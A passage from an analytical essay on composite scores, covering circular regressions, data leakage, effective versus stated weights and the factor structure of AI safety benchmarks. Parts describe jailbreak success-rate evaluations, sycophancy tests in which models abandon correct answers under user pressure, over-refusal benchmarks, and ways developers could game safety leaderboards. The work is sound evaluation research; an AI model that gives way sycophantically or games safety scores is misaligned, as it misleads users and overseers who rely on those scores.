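| 1929 | 2.80 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1941 | 3.35 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Output per worker falls by a quarter between 1917 and 1920 even though capital per worker rises. The method treats the fall as a loss of technology and lowers A from 0.95 to 0.69. Dividing by A then cancels the fall, and the result lies on a smooth curve.

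Solow (1974), in *Law of Production and Laws of Algebra*, replied that the 1957 paper had never been a test of whether an aggregate production function exists. Its method was meant to "yield an exact Cobb-Douglas and tuck everything else into the shift factor", A. For a real test, Solow replaced A with a steady time trend and reran the regression on the HUMBUG data. R-squared fell to 0.0052, and the coefficient on capital was negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

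The reply shows that the HUMBUG data fit only because the method had already calculated A from them. An economist who used a time trend instead would have noticed something was wrong. But the reply does not rebut the charge against the 1957 regression, since Solow agreed that a constant profit share guarantees the result. Shaikh asked why, in that case, Solow had remarked in 1957 on how tight the fit was and used regressions to confirm diminishing returns to capital.

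Solow did not report the same test on the American data, but Felipe and McCombie do. They report an R-squared of 0.971, nearly all of it from the time trend, and a coefficient on capital of −0.081, which is not significantly different from zero. So the real data also don't show the effect of capital that the production function predicts, although output does rise steadily.

Felipe and McCombie attribute both failures to the shape of the trend. Wages and profit rates don't grow at a constant pace, so a steady trend is a poor substitute for A, and a sufficiently flexible curve would restore the fit. This is true, but it is a weaker argument than the original. Shaikh's curve for the HUMBUG index had 16 adjustable numbers for 38 data points, and a curve that flexible can fit a lot of noise.

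In 1987 Solow raised a deeper objection, that Shaikh's algebra would apply equally to a single factory with a known technology and with inputs and output measured in physical units. He argued that an argument that could make even a real production function look like an illusion had to be flawed. Felipe and McCombie answer that the identity does not constrain physical quantities. The definitions of a worker, a machine and a widget do not fix how many widgets the factory makes, so a regression on those quantities could fail to fit. The identity enters only when someone uses prices to convert the quantities into money.

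Felipe and McCombie had already tested this with a simulation of ten firms. The true exponents in physical units were 0.25 for labour and 0.75 for capital. Each firm set its price a third above its labour cost, so wages made up 75 percent of the value of output. A regression on money values gave exponents of 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital, with an R-squared of 0.999. They then replaced the physical quantities with random numbers, so there was no technology to find. The regression on money values again gave a very good fit and the same exponents.

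This is the best evidence for discarding a circular fit, because the true answer was known and the regression reversed it. A safety index could mislead in the same way. Suppose weak resistance to misuse causes three quarters of the harm from AI systems and dishonesty causes the rest, but a publisher weights misuse resistance at one quarter and honesty at three quarters. A regression of the total on the two subscores would fit perfectly and make honesty look three times as important as misuse resistance.

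Sabatino (2026) argues in *Humbug Labor Values* that Shaikh, despite being familiar with the problem, later made a similar mistake. Shaikh had used American industry data to support the labour theory of value, which ties the value of goods to the labour needed to produce them. According to Sabatino, labour values correlate so strongly with each sector's sales because the method rearranges national accounting identities.

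### Data leakage

Data leakage has misled researchers in many fields that use machine learning. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered reports of it from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. One of the eight types of leakage they identify is using a predictor that the model should not have. For example, one study tried to predict high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it.

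Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Of the 12 papers they found with complete code and data, four claimed that complex machine-learning models beat logistic regression, a much older method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The four were by Muchlinski and colleagues (2016), Colaresi and Mahmood (2017), Wang (2019), and Kaufman and colleagues (2019). All four had leakage, and the complex models' advantage almost disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

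| Paper and measure | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Simple method, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.975 |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random case of war than to a random case of peace, so random guessing gets 0.5. For the first three rows, the simple method is the best logistic regression. For the last row, it is a rule that predicts each country will have the same outcome as the year before.

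Only the paper by Kaufman and colleagues resembles a circular regression. The other three went wrong in how they filled in missing values. Muchlinski and colleagues filled in the training and test data together, with the outcomes included. More than 95 percent of the values in their test data were missing. The other two papers reused a dataset that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in this way.

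Kaufman and colleagues tried to predict whether a country was in a civil war in a given year, but 17 of their variables could already reflect that war. Thirteen recorded the war itself in some form. Some marked the year a civil war broke out, some were other researchers' counts of the wars in progress, and some gave details such as the rebels' aims, which were blank unless a war had started. The remaining four were population, its logarithm, income per head and a score for the type of government, all of which a war can change. Kapoor and Narayanan removed the thirteen and replaced the other four with their values from an earlier year.

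The correction lowered the best model's accuracy from 0.990 to 0.974, which raised its error rate from 1 percent to 2.6 percent. The corrected model was no better than repeating last year's outcome. Kaufman and colleagues had compared their models with a rule that always predicted peace, which was right 86 percent of the time. Accuracy can therefore stay high after the leakage is removed, even if the model predicts no better than a simple rule. A safety analyst who removes the subscores from a regression should likewise compare what remains with a simple rule, such as predicting that each company will get the same score as last year.

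Leakage isn't always this damaging. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons of models with and without five kinds of leakage. Copying test cases into the training data, or using the test outcomes to choose or build predictors, raised AUC by an average of 0.015 to 0.024. Filling gaps with medians from the whole dataset made almost no difference. A similar step distorted the results of the civil-war papers far more, probably because their method of filling gaps used the outcomes and their data had many more gaps. Sharma did not test predictors that stand in for the outcome, which is the kind of leakage in a circular regression.

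### Whether a predictor is legitimate

Kapoor and Narayanan ask researchers to justify every predictor in a model by arguing that a claim based on it would be of scientific interest. No statistic can settle this, because the answer depends on the research question and on knowledge of the subject. A subscore is a legitimate predictor of a safety total if the aim is to estimate totals for systems that haven't taken every test, but not if the aim is to find out what makes systems safe.

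Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*, turned this concern into a reporting standard. Their checklist, which 19 researchers agreed on, has 32 items in eight modules. One module covers leakage, and in another researchers define the outcome they are predicting. A proper definition of a composite safety score would include the aggregation rule, and a reader could then see that the predictors are also the components of the outcome. Circularity in a published index is therefore easier to catch than the errors in the civil-war papers, which Kapoor and Narayanan say nobody could have found just by reading the papers.

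Removing the direct ingredients may not be enough. Naeem, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Restaurant Food Waste*, had no large public dataset of measured waste, so they calculated the outcome themselves:

waste = α × food prepared × (1 − β × share sold) + random noise,

where α and β are fixed numbers. They applied this formula to 77,980 daily restaurant records and trained a random forest to predict the result.

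With every predictor included, R-squared was 0.997. Naeem and colleagues then removed the amounts of food prepared and sold, the two quantities in the formula, and R-squared fell only to 0.990. The model could still use the number of orders, from which they had estimated the food prepared. When they removed that too, R-squared fell to 0.817.

Even the 0.817 measures how well the model predicts a formula, as Naeem and colleagues say. They nevertheless describe menu variety and the size of the premises as the main drivers of predicted waste. A restaurant owner could learn from those results which kinds of restaurant get high values from the formula, but not whether a shorter menu would reduce actual waste, because nobody weighed any.

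A regression that explains an AI safety score can be circular even if it uses none of the subscores. Suppose someone regresses EuroSafeAI's total on the share of propaganda requests each model refuses. If those refusals count towards the subscore for sociopolitical harm, they are already part of the total. The same applies to the evidence behind a company's grades in the AI Safety Index. If the experts took into account whether a company had published a safety framework, the framework is a poor candidate for explaining the company's overall score. The number of people the company employs would be a better candidate, provided that it played no part in the grades.

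We infer this danger for AI scorecards from the algebra and from what happened in other fields. Trained researchers in those fields have made the mistake and reviewers have missed it, but that doesn't show how often it happens with safety scores.

### How much to discard

On the strictest version of this view, analysts should discard everything a circular regression produces. Solow's exchange with an earlier critic, Warren Hogan, suggests a limit to it. In 1958 Hogan objected that the method in Solow's growth paper left no room for error as long as the profit share was constant. Solow conceded that the method was tautological, but replied that "not all tautology is bad". A calculation that has to add up can still divide a total into useful parts. Solow's calculation attributed seven eighths of the growth in American output per hour to technical change and one eighth to extra capital.

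Solow's arithmetic is correct, but Felipe and McCombie dispute his use of "technical change" as the name for the larger part of growth in output per worker. By the accounting identity, that part equals the growth of wages and profit rates, each weighted by its share of output. It may or may not have anything to do with better technology.

The same distinction applies to a safety total. It is useful to know how much each subscore contributes to the spread of the totals, as long as nobody calls the largest contributor the main driver of safety. The correlations among the subscores are also worth keeping, because the aggregation rule doesn't determine them. The strongest case is for discarding the R-squared and any causal reading of the coefficients.

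## The view that the regression is a useful check on an index's weights

The designers of an index choose its weights, but the weights alone don't determine how much each subscore affects the ranking. Some statisticians therefore deliberately relate an index to its own subscores to check whether each one matters as much as the designers intended.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, make the case for this check, arguing that designers and readers treat weights as statements of importance. In one common procedure, experts each give more of their 100 tokens to the components they consider more important. But in a weighted mean, a weight is a rate of exchange. If honesty has a weight of 0.4 and privacy 0.2, a system can make up for losing one point on honesty by gaining two on privacy. The ranking depends on how far apart the systems are on each subscore and on which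 subscores rise and fall together, as well as on the weights.

### The correlation ratio

Paruolo and colleagues measure a component's importance by the *correlation ratio*, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. For a total T and a subscore x,

correlation ratio = variance of E(T | x) / variance of T,

where E(T | x) is the expected total of a system with a given value of x. Imagine sorting the systems into groups with the same subscore and taking each group's average total. If x has no bearing on the total, the averages are all the same and the ratio is 0. If x settles the total completely, the ratio is 1. In practice few systems share exactly the same subscore, so analysts fit a smooth curve to a plot of T against x and use the variance of the curve's heights.

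If the curve is a straight line, its slope is the covariance of x and T divided by the variance of x. The variance of its heights is the slope squared times the variance of x, which gives

correlation ratio = (covariance of x and T)² / (variance of x × variance of T).

The squared correlation is the R-squared from a regression on x alone. When the relation is curved, the correlation ratio is higher. For a U-shaped relation, R-squared can be close to 0 while the correlation ratio is close to 1.

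Suppose an index gives equal weight to honesty and privacy, which are unrelated and have variances of 1 and 9. The variance of the total is

(½)² × 1 + (½)² × 9 = 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

Honesty accounts for 10 percent of the variance in the composite score and privacy for 90 percent. The ranking therefore depends mostly on privacy, even though the two subscores have equal weights. Weighting honesty at three quarters and privacy at one quarter would equalize their contributions, as would dividing each subscore by its standard deviation before averaging.

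Correlations can unbalance an index even when the variances are equal. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who averages lecturers' scores for publications, teaching and administration. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications. The correlation ratios are 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two, so a lecturer might complain that the dean values teaching almost three times as much as research.

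The dean's three ratios add up to more than 1 because the variation that teaching and administration share is counted in both of their ratios. An older measure, which Stanley and Wang introduced in 1968, divides the covariance between the weighted subscore and the total by the variance of the total. Its values always add up to 1, and here they are 0.23, 0.39 and 0.39. They can be negative, however, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. Teaching is 2.9 times as important as publications by the dean's ratios and 1.7 times by the older measure, so anyone who reports an *effective weight* needs to say how they calculated it.

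### Stated and effective weights in published indices

Paruolo and colleagues applied the correlation ratio to six indices of universities and countries. For each index, the table shows the component whose effective weight most exceeds its stated weight, followed by the one that falls furthest short. The effective weights are correlation ratios, rescaled to sum to 100 percent within each index.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Effective weight |
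|---|---|---|---|
| Academic Ranking of World Universities, 2008 | Performance relative to staff numbers | 10% | 17% |
| | Articles in citation indices | 20% | 15% |
| *Times Higher Education* ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions | 10% | 24% |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 9% |
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Enrolment in education | 11% | 25% |
| | Life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | Income | 33% | 34% |
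| | Life expectancy | 33% | 32% |
| Index of African Governance | Rule of law | 20% | 26% |
| | Human development | 20% | 17% |
| Sustainable Society Index | Sustainable use of resources | 30% | 59% |
| | Sustainable world | 30% | 6% |

The four components of the 2009 Human Development Index correlate at 0.74 on average, so they rank countries in much the same order. Their correlation ratios all lie between 0.78 and 0.84, even though their stated weights range from 11 to 33 percent. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". Similarly, five of the AI Safety Index's six domains track the overall mean so closely that moderate changes to their weights would probably make little difference to the ranking.

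The Sustainable Society Index has the opposite problem. Some of its components are negatively correlated, so countries that score high on one tend to score low on another. "Sustainable world" has one of the two largest stated weights but almost no effect on the order of the countries. The index's developers discussed this with Paruolo and colleagues, who judged the next version considerably better balanced. The check can therefore lead to changes in an index.

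The squared correlations given earlier for EuroSafeAI's index, rescaled to sum to 100 percent, are 40 percent for human rights, 49 percent for sociopolitical harm and 11 percent for anti-authoritarian alignment. If the designers meant the three to influence the ranking equally, anti-authoritarian alignment has a third of the influence they intended.

The comparison is flawed when the stated weights are unequal, because variance depends on the square of a weight. If two unrelated subscores have the same variance and weights of two thirds and one third, they account for 80 and 20 percent of the index's variance. An index can therefore fail the check even if its data are balanced, because its designers meant "twice as important" to refer to points, not variance. Paruolo and colleagues acknowledge that they are comparing squared quantities with unsquared ones. Squaring cannot explain their result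 for the 2009 Human Development Index, though, because it would have pushed the effective weights further apart, and those weights were almost equal.

### Choosing weights to match intentions

A designer who finds that the effective weights are wrong might try to correct them by changing the stated weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the stated weights that would give each component its intended squared correlation with the total, relative to the others. Each index has only one such set of weights, and for four of the five indices they tried, that set included negative weights. A country's total would then fall when it did better on a negatively weighted component, which few designers could defend.

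Two of the same researchers returned to the problem in Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), *Weights and importance in composite indicators*. This time they used a computer to search for the stated weights that would bring the effective weights closest to their targets, allowing for curved relations. They also split each correlation ratio into the component's separate influence and the influence that comes from its correlation with the other components. To measure the separate influence, they predicted the component from all the others and calculated the correlation ratio between the *residual*, the part that the prediction missed, and the total. If nearly all of a component's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight will have little effect.

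One of their cases was the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining.

| Component | Stated weight | Effective weight | Weight needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional and legal setting | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Reporting practices | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Safeguards and quality controls | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.46 |
| Enabling environment | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

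The designers wanted the reporting practices component to count twice as much as any other, but it counts barely more than safeguards, with which it is strongly correlated. When Becker and colleagues ruled out negative weights, the best solution gave reporting practices a weight of almost 1 and the other three components zero. Even then, reporting practices had an effective weight of only 0.37, and the other three shared the remaining 0.63.

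A subscore can therefore have a large effective weight even if it isn't in the total, as long as it correlates with a subscore that is. Under the new weights, a country that improved only its safeguards would not raise its total.

The remedy works better when the components are nearly unrelated. The Water Retention Index, which covers 4,789 European river catchments, weights its five components equally. The slope of the land had an effective weight of 0.31, three times that of groundwater. Weights ranging from 0.10 to 0.29 gave all five an effective weight of 0.20. Becker and colleagues still advise designers not to adopt such weights blindly, and to use them mainly to learn which components make little difference.

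### Recovering an undisclosed rule

A regression can also reveal an aggregation rule that a publisher does not disclose. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of the same 924 companies from six sources. Investors use these ratings to judge how responsibly companies behave. The ratings correlated with each other at only 0.54 on average, whereas credit ratings from different agencies correlate at about 0.99.

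Berg and colleagues sorted the 709 indicators behind the ratings into 64 categories and averaged each agency's indicators within each category. They then regressed each agency's overall rating on its own category scores, without allowing negative weights. The table gives the R-squared for the 2014 ratings, for a randomly chosen tenth of companies left out of the fitting, and for a new regression on 2017 data.

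| Source | 2014 | Companies left out | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD | 0.99 | 0.98 | no data |
| S&P Global | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Moody's ESG | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Refinitiv | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Sustainalytics | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| MSCI | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

KLD has the best fit (0.99) but is the least informative case, because the regression only recovers a sum that Berg and colleagues calculated themselves. KLD publishes strengths and weaknesses without an overall rating, so they made one by adding up the strengths and subtracting the weaknesses.

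For the other five, they did not know the exact rule, so a weighted sum might have fitted badly. It did fit less well for MSCI, apparently because MSCI's weights vary by industry. Within single industries, R-squared was well above 0.90. A poor fit in this kind of regression is useful because it shows that the assumed formula is wrong.

The estimated weights also show what each agency rewards most. The three largest were for diversity, environmental policy and labour practices at Moody's, and for climate risk management, product safety and executive pay at KLD.

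It would be hard to do the same for most AI safety scores because they cover so few systems. The AI Safety Index, for example, has far more indicators than companies, so a regression of the experts' grades on all the indicators would almost certainly fit perfectly and could not recover how the experts had weighed them.

Berg and colleagues then asked why the ratings disagree. For each pair, they divided the differences into three parts:

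- *scope*, the difference due to categories that only one of the two covers;
- *measurement*, the difference that remains on shared categories when both ratings use the same weights;
- *weight*, whatever is left.

On average, measurement contributed 56 percent of the disagreement, scope 38 percent and weight 6 percent. Another calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weight still contributed little. So even if the agencies agreed on every weight, most of their disagreement would remain. If the same is true of AI safety indices, anyone explaining why two of them rank the same models differently should look first at what each one tests and how it scores the answers.

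Recovering a rule also doesn't show that it is a good one. Investors can check credit ratings against later defaults, but ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome like this, as Berg (2025) points out in a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*. A company could use the recovered weights to raise its ESG rating, but the weights are not evidence that it would be behaving more responsibly by doing so.

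### A different set of systems

Stated weights depend only on the formula, but effective weights also depend on which systems the index covers. One example is a safety index that averages two subscores for five models.

| Model | Honesty | Resistance to misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 88 | 74 |
| 2 | 60 | 92 | 76 |
| 3 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
| 4 | 80 | 92 | 86 |
| 5 | 70 | 40 | 55 |

Resistance to misuse has a squared correlation of 0.83 with the total score, and honesty has 0.17. If Model 5's developer withdraws it, the figures become 0.04 for resistance to misuse and 0.96 for honesty, even though neither the formula nor the behavior of the other four models has changed.

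A recent benchmark shows the same dependence in real data. Park and Kim (2026), in *PRISM-VLM*, tested 42 small models that process images and text. They combined seven subscores by a harmonic mean, which divides the number of subscores by the sum of their reciprocals and punishes a low subscore even more than a geometric mean does. Their effective weight is not a share of variance. It measures how fast a model's total would rise for a small gain on one subscore, relative to the same gain on the others:

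effective weight of a subscore s = (1/s²) / (sum of 1/s² over all seven subscores).

All seven subscores have a stated weight of one seventh, or 0.14. Resistance to sycophancy (giving way to the user) has an average effective weight of 0.26 across the 42 models. But five of the models scored below 0.1 on that test, and for each of them it has 77 to 99 percent of the weight. Without those five, the average is about 0.17. Park and Kim warn that the figures reflect the current pool of models and are not a fixed property of the benchmark.

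Two definitions of effective weight also give very different results in their data. The effective weight of accuracy on ordinary questions is only about 0.08 by their formula, but 0.62 when measured as its squared correlation with the total. Accurate models also tend to do well on several of the other tests, which raises the squared correlation.

### From the total to safety

Paruolo and colleagues also suggest using the correlation ratio to help a country or university decide where to intervene to improve its overall score. This makes some sense, because a subscore that varies widely may offer more room for improvement. In the example with variances of 1 and 9, raising honesty from one standard deviation below average to one above adds 1 point to the total, while doing the same for privacy adds 3 points.

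The advice can fail because the ratio includes influence that comes from other components. In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment and life expectancy had almost the same correlation ratio, but life expectancy had three times the stated weight, so the same improvement on the index's common scale would add three times as much to the total through life expectancy. Some systems also have no room to improve on the component with the highest effective weight. In EuroSafeAI's index, that component is resistance to sociopolitical harm, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already scores 100 on it.

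Even good advice on raising a total score may do little to improve safety. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026), a study of leaderboards for general ability, finds that models near the top can change rank by improving on relatively few tasks. A developer could do the same on a safety leaderboard.

A subscore's name can also mislead. The sycophancy subscore has nearly twice its stated weight in Park and Kim's total, but this doesn't show that sycophancy is what most needs fixing in these models. The test pressures a model up to three times and ends as soon as the model changes a correct answer. Only the third attempt suggests a wrong answer, and about two thirds of the changes happened before it, when the user had only asked the model to reconsider or expressed doubt.

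Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 0.08 overall on the test. Its resistance to adopting a suggested wrong answer is somewhere between 0.29 and 0.78. Park and Kim also say they have not shown that their scores predict incidents or other outcomes once models are in use.

An effective weight can even be zero for the most serious danger an index covers. Suppose every model scores 20 out of 100 on refusing to help with biological weapons. Since the subscore doesn't vary, it accounts for none of the variation in the totals, whatever its stated weight. A reader who is correctly told that it has no influence on the ranking could wrongly conclude that it has little to do with safety. If every developer then raised the score to 90, neither the ranking nor the effective weight would change, but people would find it much harder to get help with a biological weapon.

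## The view that the fit reflects one underlying trait

When subscores are strongly correlated, a few of them can predict the total closely. The correlations may exist because some AI systems are generally safer than others, and each subscore partly measures that same trait. In that case, the close fit partly reflects a real difference between AI systems.

Evidence for this view has to come from the correlations among the subscores, not from the perfect fit of a regression on all of them. For example, scores in most domains of the AI Safety Index are closely correlated, but the experts' general impressions of each company could also explain that.

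### Symptoms and ingredients

*A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes reflective from formative indexes by causal direction. In a *reflective* index, a trait that exists apart from the subscores produces them, as flu produces fever and a cough. In a *formative* index, the subscores together define the concept being measured.

The Apgar score, which doctors and midwives give newborns, is formative. It adds up ratings of five signs, such as heart rate and breathing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a composite whose parts need not correlate. A baby with a good heart rate and poor breathing needs help, whether or not the two signs are usually correlated.

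A reflective index makes a stronger claim, which can be written as an equation. Suppose each of k subscores has a variance of 1 and follows

xᵢ = λF + eᵢ,

where F is the trait, also with a variance of 1, λ is the strength of its influence, and eᵢ is an error unrelated to the trait or to the other errors. F is a *common factor*, and any two subscores correlate at r = λ². For the plain sum of the subscores,

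R-squared between the total and the trait = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

With six subscores, the trait accounts for 96 percent of the variation in the total if the correlation between each pair of subscores, r, is 0.8, 86 percent if r is 0.5 and none if r is 0. Regressing the total on the six subscores gives an R-squared of 1 in all three cases, so this R-squared doesn't measure how well the total reflects the trait.

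*AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this single-factor model with one in which every benchmark measures a separate ability and no two benchmarks correlate. Real collections of benchmarks can fall anywhere between the two.

The type of index also affects what a higher subscore means. If a developer trains a model to pass one benchmark, the model is safer by definition under a formative index. Under a reflective index, the subscore and the total go up but the trait may not have changed, just as an ice bath lowers a patient's temperature without curing the flu.

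Correlations alone can't show whether an index reflects one underlying trait or combines separate ones (a formative index), because separate traits can also correlate. It is more useful to check whether the subscores are interchangeable, as several similar jailbreak tests would be. Scores for honesty and resistance to misuse are not interchangeable, so by this criterion most broad safety indices are formative. If a few of their subscores predict the total well, the separate traits happen to correlate in the systems tested so far.

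### Capability as the common trait

Even when safety subscores share a trait, that trait may not be safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability. They tested 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across the models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum, the first principal component, is their capabilities score, and it captures 70.8 percent of the variance in the twelve benchmarks.

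Ren and colleagues next calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each of a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher means safer. The table gives some of the results.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
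| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.332 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

None of these correlations is circular, because the capabilities score contains none of the safety benchmarks. ETHICS could have correlated with it at any value from −1 to 1, and the correlations for several other safety benchmarks were negative. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correlates with the capabilities score at 0.832, almost the same as ETHICS, but it is one of the twelve benchmarks in the score. A model that answers more MMLU questions correctly therefore gets a higher capabilities score by formula.

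The average squared correlation between the score's ingredients and their first principal component always equals the share of variance that the component captures. A share of 70.8 percent therefore implies a typical correlation of about 0.84, the square root of 0.708. The twelve rank correlations that Ren and colleagues list for the ingredients average 0.83, so they provide almost no information beyond the 70.8 percent.

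The overlap inflates these figures only slightly, because the twelve benchmarks are already strongly related, with an average correlation of 0.675. If every pair correlated at that value, each of them would correlate with the score at 0.84, and a thirteenth capability benchmark left out of the score would correlate with it at 0.81. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench are all close to 0.81, so by this measure they are hard to tell apart from additional capability benchmarks.

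An index that averaged those three benchmarks would probably show the close fit that a common factor predicts, but that factor would be capability. A developer could then raise its safety total just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they find that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested are open to it. They add that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good.

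Eight of the 26 models are different sizes of one model, Qwen1.5, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Model size could explain much of the pattern. MT-Bench scores have a correlation of 0.798 with the computing power used in training, slightly higher than their correlation with the capabilities score.

### One factor for capability, several for safety

Later studies have also found a strong general factor for capability. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks.

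Krakauer warns against treating such a factor as a cause. Psychologists have argued since the early twentieth century over whether the general factor in human intelligence tests is a real mental capacity or just a summary of correlations. The tests might correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or because abilities help each other to develop. Among AI models, benchmark scores could also correlate because later models are better at almost everything. If a sample mixes old and new models, the scores will correlate even if they are uncorrelated among models of the same age.

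The factor may also weaken over time. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variation fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer treats this result as provisional. The first group has eight models and the second only four, and with four models the first component accounts for at least a third of the variation whatever the data.

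Safety benchmarks hold together much less well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and had complete enough data on 134 of them to look for common factors. One factor explains 47 percent of the variation between models and fits the correlations poorly. Three factors explain 77 percent:

- *refusal strictness*, measured by three benchmarks of harmful requests and, in reverse, by OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering requests that only look harmful;
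- *truthfulness*, measured by TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer;
- *contextual harm*, measured by AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01, but strictness and contextual harm correlate at 0.65. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat the factor names as summaries and say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three. The third factor is especially doubtful because it may come from the scoring method. Its two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight scored by searching the reply for set phrases.

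Desai and colleagues provide evidence that scoring methods can have this effect. They ran 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, and kept 48 after excluding those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. They then tried to predict how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates from whether both are meant to measure the same concept and whether a language model judges the answers in both. Having a language model judge both predicted a higher correlation (a coefficient of 0.526), but sharing a concept did not (−0.058). When they distinguished three answer formats instead, a shared concept did predict a higher correlation, but a shared format predicted an increase twice as large.

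Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often disagree. Within refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection, many pairs of benchmarks rank the models in unrelated or even opposite orders. To check this on single answers, they hid a fifth of the answers for each pair of benchmarks and predicted them from the rest, using either one trait for both benchmarks or a separate trait for each. For pairs measuring the same concept, separate traits improved the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The gain was largest, at 0.062, when a refusal benchmark was paired with an excessive-refusal benchmark.

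AI agents show even less sign of a general safety factor. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between its benchmarks. A standard test for the number of factors found none, though it could easily miss one with 18 models. Smaller samples can be very unreliable too. Two of the study's safety measures correlated at −0.64 across the first seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but at 0.02 across all 18.

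Narrower traits seem to exist. AgentHarm, which tests agents on harmful tasks, and a separate jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests. Their scores correlate at 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. *Safety, or Just Capability?* therefore treats this correlation as agreement about that behaviour, not as evidence of general safety.

The results for refusal also show that a shared trait doesn't guarantee a close fit. Across the 134 models, the correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and two of the harmful-request benchmarks are between −0.77 and −0.67. If an index averages two subscores with equal variances and a correlation of −0.7, each subscore alone accounts for only (1 − 0.7)/2, or 15 percent, of the variation in the index. Strictness moves the two subscores in opposite directions, so its effects mostly cancel out in the average.

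If an index combined three harmful-request benchmarks with one benchmark of excessive refusal, a developer could raise the total by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, because the gains on the three could outweigh the loss on the one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore recommend reporting distinct traits separately and justifying the weights of any total that combines them.

### Two composites with built-in overlap

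Subscores can also correlate because one is calculated from another. Pal tested twelve models with 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak prompts. The composite score combines four results, each rescaled from 0 for the worst model to 100 for the best:

- the share of requests that succeeded inside jailbreak prompts;
- the share of incoherent replies to those prompts;
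- the *uplift*, which is the jailbreak success rate minus the plain success rate;
- the gap between success rates for cybercrime and for chemical, biological and similar weapons.

The uplift and the jailbreak success rate correlate at 0.996, and Pal says that the composite therefore counts the success rate twice. Subtraction alone nearly produces this correlation, so it is not strong evidence of a common factor. Jailbreak success rates range from 9.4 to 70.8 percent, while plain success rates range from 1.8 to 16.8 percent, so subtracting the plain rate to get the uplift changes little. With spreads like these, the uplift would correlate with the jailbreak rate at about 0.97 even if the plain and jailbreak rates were unrelated.

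The same data contain better evidence of a shared trait. The plain and jailbreak success rates come from separate replies, and neither enters the other's formula, yet their rank correlation is 0.96. Models that comply with plain requests more often also tend to comply with jailbreaks more often, at least among these twelve, which range from very small models to some of the largest.

Double counting matters most for a model whose strengths are uneven. Mixtral-8x7B rarely produces incoherent replies, but jailbreaks often work on it. Its composite score is about 58, while the geometric mean of its three subscores other than uplift is about 62.

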